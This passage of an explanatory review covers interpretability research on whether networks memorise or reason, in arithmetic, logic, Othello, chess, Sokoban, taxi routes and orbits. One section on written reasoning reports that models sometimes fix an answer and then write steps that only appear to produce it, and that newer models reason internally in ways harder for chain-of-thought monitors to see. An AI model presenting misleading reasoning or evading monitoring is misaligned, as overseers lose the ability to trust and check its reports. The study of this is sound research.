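Narrow rules can also store memorised exceptions. In the experiment described earlier, Du and colleagues taught a small network some false sums, but it still calculated the true ones internally. When they supplied the first digit of the true answer, the network completed the rest almost perfectly, even though it had memorised a false answer.

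To find out how the network stored the false answers, Du and colleagues compared it with a copy saved before it had memorised them. One false answer was 6108 for 3536 + 4028, which actually equals 7564. In the earlier copy, one neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorisation it still followed this pattern on most additions, but its activity on 3536 + 4028 had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, which weakened the support for the true answer. They call such exceptions "outlier heuristics".

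They then replaced the activity of whole MLP layers with activity from the earlier copy. Doing this in the higher layers greatly weakened the memorised answers but hardly affected ordinary sums. The memorised answers thus depended on small changes to the mechanism for correct addition, not on a separate table of stored answers.

The dependence goes only one way. On the questions about mentors and crushes, most of the circuit for correct answers was inside the larger circuit for memorised ones. Disabling important attention heads also harmed correct answers more, because the network had spread each memorised answer over several parts of the question. These results come from very small networks that had to learn random errors, so they do not show that a large model stores true facts in the same way.

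### Removing memorised text from a larger model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorisation from reasoning in OLMo-2 7B, an open model, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally.

Like influence functions, the researchers' method uses the curvature of the average training loss. Moving the weights in a direction that many texts depend on worsens predictions across all of them, so the average loss curves sharply. If a direction serves only one memorised passage, moving the weights along it greatly affects that passage but hardly changes predictions for other texts, so the average loss is almost flat. The researchers estimated these curvatures from about 20 million tokens, then removed the flattest directions from the MLPs in three layers.

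This edit reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model could continue word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For memorised historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on each kind of task.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
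| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning evidently does not need the parts of a model that recite text, but mathematics needs some of them. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same correct steps, ending in 20 + 80 + 160, but the edited model then got the sum wrong, answering 220 where the original answered 260.

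Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic after the edit. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. The edit would damage both, including any neurons that implement the narrow rules found by Nikankin and colleagues. So this loss does not prove that the model had been recalling answers.

The results for facts support this caution. After the edit, accuracy was almost unchanged on common types of facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the rarest type, company chief executives. The model must have memorised both, so the edit seems to separate widely used mechanisms from rarely used ones, which is not quite the same as separating reasoning from memory. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

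### Logic in stages

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how large language models solve logic problems. A typical problem states that A is true, B is false, and C means "not A or not B", then asks for the value of C. The answer is true, but it becomes false if B is changed to true. The problems covered 11 rules of logic, and the harder ones required the model to derive an intermediate value first. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

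The researchers stored a model's activity on the original problem, then inserted parts of it while the model worked on the changed version. They measured how far this shifted the answer. For instance, if the probability of "true" rises from 10% to 70%, its lead over "false" goes from −80 to +40 percentage points, a shift of 120. In a second experiment, they replaced the activity for the facts, the expression or the question with an average.

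The facts mattered most in the early layers, the expression in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. This order held when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, so it does not merely follow the order of the text. Information gathered at the last token of each part, such as the word "false" at the end of "B is false".

The researchers analysed only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. The table gives its accuracy when the facts came first.

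| Model | Original problem correct, % | Both versions correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 38.4 |

Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so some of the correct pairs from Mistral and Llama may be lucky guesses. The evidence is stronger for the two Qwen models.

The stages are consistent with a procedure that looks up the facts and applies the expression to them. But a rule with two variables has only four combinations of true and false, so a model could instead have memorized the result of each combination for each familiar rule. The variable names were random, so the model probably did not recall whole problems, but it could still have memorized these results. A stricter test would define an invented logical operation in the prompt and check whether the same stages produce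 the right answers.

### What written reasoning reveals

Claude described carrying the 1 only after it had answered, so the description could not have helped produce the answer. Steps written before the answer can affect it, because the model reads them as it continues. In the sheep problem, the written 80 and 160 could serve as intermediate results. Experimenters could test this by changing 160 to 170 before the model finishes. A model that relies on the written number should answer 270, while one that has already computed its answer may still write 260.

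Models sometimes settle on an answer before working out the steps. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, an Alignment Forum discussion of Anthropic's findings, describes a mathematics example in which Claude chose the final number and then found steps that led to it. A reader of the text alone could mistake these steps for the calculation that produced the number.

Even when the written steps contribute to the answer, they don't show how the model gets from one step to the next. The original and edited versions of OLMo wrote the same sum but got different results, and nothing in the text before the answer revealed the damage. Written reasoning can show which method a model attempts and which intermediate values it has available, but not whether it recalls the result of 20 + 80 + 160 or calculates it.

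A model's written reasoning may also omit whole steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link this ability to pre-training and report that models that predict text better also reason better without writing. A newer model may do much of its reasoning internally, so a short written solution is weak evidence that it recalled the answer.

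## Looking inside: whether networks track a game and plan ahead

Unlike an arithmetic problem, a game changes with every move, so a network that works out its moves should represent the current position. If it plans, it should also represent moves it has not yet made. As with arithmetic, finding these representations does not show that the network uses them, so researchers also edit them and check whether the network's play changes to match.

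### Reading and editing an Othello board

Othello-GPT is the best-known early example. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer network, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board.

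On new games, the model's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which are simpler, were wrong on more than 20%. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes do work if they label each disc as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

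To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting wrong and missing moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the edited board. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network could not have memorised moves for such boards, so it must have used the edited board to predict them.

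In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

Even if the board can be read from inside a network, the network could be using many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than applying the rules of Othello in a general way. Llama uses similarly narrow rules for arithmetic. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of a similar shortcut. When Othello models were trained on small new tasks that depended on the whole board, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Li's editing experiment still shows that the board information affects play, but local rules may explain how the network builds and uses that information.

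### Future moves in a chess network

Othello-GPT learned to choose legal moves rather than good ones, which does not require planning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero, the program that Pleiss and colleagues used as a standard of strong play. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. The researchers studied the network without the search program. The network has 109 million weights and chooses a move in a single pass through its layers. It processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token, so the researchers could look for information about a move on the squares involved.

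In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate, its activity for h4 should affect that choice before any piece has moved there.

The researchers made a small change to each board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. They then patched activity from the changed board into Leela's run on the original, one square at a time. Patching the destination of the future move lowered the correct move's probability by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. As expected, the square that the researchers had changed and the destination of the immediate move also had large effects. The most important of the remaining squares had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

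One attention head often carried information from the future move's square back to the immediate move's square. When the researchers set this single connection to zero, the correct move's probability fell by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

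These results come from about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker network did not. They show that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

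### Solutions that Leela finds and discards

Leela does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activity from each layer through Leela's output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output was wrong.

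Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. A probe could read the future move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions, had overridden the solution.

To test this, they altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit made Leela solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safety was sometimes useful.

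In these puzzles, a habit learned from common positions overrode a calculated solution. Similarly, a memorised false answer replaced the true sum in the last layers of Du and colleagues' addition network. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the procedure for finding the right one, and researchers who find such a procedure can't assume that it determines what the network does.

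### Planned routes in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in program for simulating moves. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted whether the player would step onto the square and from which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, but it did far better than a probe that received the board itself. The network had therefore computed information about its future moves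 that was not simply visible on the board.

Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive rounds of computation. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers gave the network extra time by making it stand still for five steps.

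The researchers then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route after they edited its final layer.

| Route that the researchers edited | Edit based on the probe, % | Random edit of similar size, % |
|---|---|---|
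| The player's path | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| The path of a box | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Without the edits, the network took the short route, so the edited plan must have caused the change.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a network that plays Sokoban plans its moves. Certain parts of its memory store the direction it will push a box from each square, and its connections extend the route from one square to the next. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can form.

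This is hard to explain as recall or substitution, because the network builds a route, detects that it fails and tries another. Bush and colleagues also found examples of the network adapting its plans in unfamiliar levels, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared during play. But the network plays one kind of game on a small grid, where it can store a plan square by square, and a language model has no such grid.

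### A rhyme chosen before the line

Language models can nevertheless prepare words well before they write them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second.

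When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", which did not rhyme. The words leading up to the ending changed too, so Claude had written the line to fit its planned ending.

The result meets the same standard as the Sokoban experiments, because changing the planned word changed what the model wrote. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and Claude had probably seen many rhyming couplets in training. The result shows that a language model can choose a goal and work towards it, but not that it can search for a solution when most attempts fail.

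### Good directions from a poor map

Other researchers have found networks that do well at a task but seem to lack a sound representation of the world behind it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-east, and the networks never saw a map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after the researchers slightly altered the street lengths, and a third from random routes. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

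Checking whether a network makes legal moves can be a very weak test of whether it tracks the board. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random stores nothing about the board, but its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore used two stricter measures, compression and distinction recall. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination must allow the same continuations, and compression measures how often the network treats them that way. If two routes lead to different places, some continuation must be legal after one but not the other, though the difference may appear only several turns later. Distinction recall is the share of these differences that the network recognises. A perfect map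 would score 1 on both.

The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. The last column of the table shows how often the network still produced a valid route when each turn had a 10% chance of replacement.

| Training routes | Legal next turns, % | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8 |
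| Shortest, with altered street lengths | Almost 100 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3 |
| Random wandering | Almost 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 |

The researchers drew the map implied by the wandering network's routes, and it contained impossible streets and flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that even this network was far from having learned the street map.

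Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on wandering. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activity with at least 90% accuracy. In 200 tests, they changed its internal representation of its position to a different intersection next to the destination. It chose the correct move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used a random intersection's representation instead.

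According to this analysis, the network represented the map well but sometimes failed to track the current position on it. It stored more than 4,500 intersections in a small space, so their representations overlapped. Late in a long ride, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the true position weakened and the signal for a wrong intersection could become stronger. Such situations were very rare in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

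They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network had the correct position at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. A low compression score can therefore mean that the network loses track of its position during the continuation, not that it confuses the two routes.

However, Beckmann and colleagues confirmed that the two networks trained on shortest routes had poor maps. The same method could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections with at least 90% accuracy. These networks gave excellent directions on ordinary trips, but a few detours made them fail.

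Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games scored well on both measures and handled forced moves, while one trained on championship games scored poorly on both and failed when moves were forced. Random play produces many positions that experts avoid. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for a purpose, so they may be more like the networks trained on championship games and shortest routes than those trained on random data.

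Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues could be true, and its compression score was only 0.21. Given the reanalysis of the taxi networks, we can't tell from this score alone whether GPT-4 represented the possible arrangements badly or represented them well but used them incorrectly.

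### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested what a network does with a new task. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some rules over others when a few examples fit several. A network that has learned the structure of a game should favour rules that depend on the state of the game.

For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained the network on a few labelled games and let it predict labels for others. Their two measures were:

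respecting state = share of pairs with the same board that receive the same label

distinguishing state = 1 − share of pairs with different boards that receive the same label

Both measures are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The researchers checked only whether the network's answers depended on the board, not whether they were accurate, because the correct label of a new board is arbitrary.

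In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers used a program to find a formula that fitted these predictions, the program produced nonsensical laws that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

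A network can predict a planet's motion accurately without using Newton's law of gravity, by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continuing the curve. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with gravity.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found evidence that networks do this. They noted that the original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 ranges and treated each range as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which ranges were next to each other, and it did so imperfectly. They entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, then varied how many past positions the network received. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from the network's activity, where 1 is perfect.

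| Past positions visible | Gravitational force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions represented the ellipse more precisely and made better predictions. It had a sound description of the orbit, though not the one Vafa and colleagues tested for. A network can therefore fail a test for one model of the world because it has learned another that suits its training task.

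The reading of the force in the other network is weaker evidence that it discovered Newton's law. The force on a planet is proportional to its acceleration, which is roughly:

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) ÷ (time step)²

A network that predicts the third position from the first two therefore contains nearly everything a linear probe needs to calculate the force. To show that the network has learned a law, experimenters would have to test whether it uses the force in a new task, as Vafa and colleagues did.

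### From small networks to reasoning models

Leela's network chooses one move from one position in a single pass. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, with a separate pass for each that takes the earlier text as input. Its plan could be partly in that text and partly in its internal activity. An experiment on one pass cannot show how the two work together over a long solution.

Probing and patching also require access to a model's weights, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep private for their leading models. Outsiders therefore cannot check, for example, whether GPT-6 Astra had an internal representation of the ARC-AGI-3 games that matched its written notes. Researchers can probe and patch open reasoning models such as Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1, but current methods still explain only a small part of what a large model does. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between models'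 abilities and researchers' understanding of how they work may widen as models grow.

Some researchers study broad patterns in large models instead of individual mechanisms. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how activity is spread across the final layer of open models with up to about 70 billion weights. On harder questions, a smaller share of the numbers in that layer carried most of the activity. When they trained a small network from scratch, its activity became more spread out as it mastered its training data, so they link concentrated activity to unfamiliar problems.

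This measure could help show when a model has moved beyond familiar material, but it does not separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. The study included Qwen2.5 models and used MATH-500 as one of its tests. Wu and colleagues found that at least some Qwen2.5 models had partly memorised MATH-500. The pattern is clear across many questions but too noisy for single ones. Jin and colleagues had the models answer without written reasoning because the pattern was less stable with it.

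Predicting a failure that nobody has yet observed is a strong test of any internal explanation. Beckmann and colleagues explained failures that Vafa and colleagues had already reported. They also weakened the position signal and added noise in rides that were going well, which made the network choose illegal moves. Sandmann and colleagues found Leela's discarded solutions by comparing its layers with known answers. Neither team used its explanation to predict which new rides or puzzles the network would get wrong.

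Tower of Hanoi would be a good puzzle for trying this with a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 usually fails with 8 disks, and a simple program can calculate the correct position after every move. Researchers could train probes to read each disk's position from the model's activity while it writes its solution. If the internal position became wrong several moves before the first illegal move, they could predict the error before the model wrote it. They could then correct the internal position and see whether the model recovered. If it did, it had lost track of the disks, but if it still chose a wrong move from the correct position, its method would be at fault.
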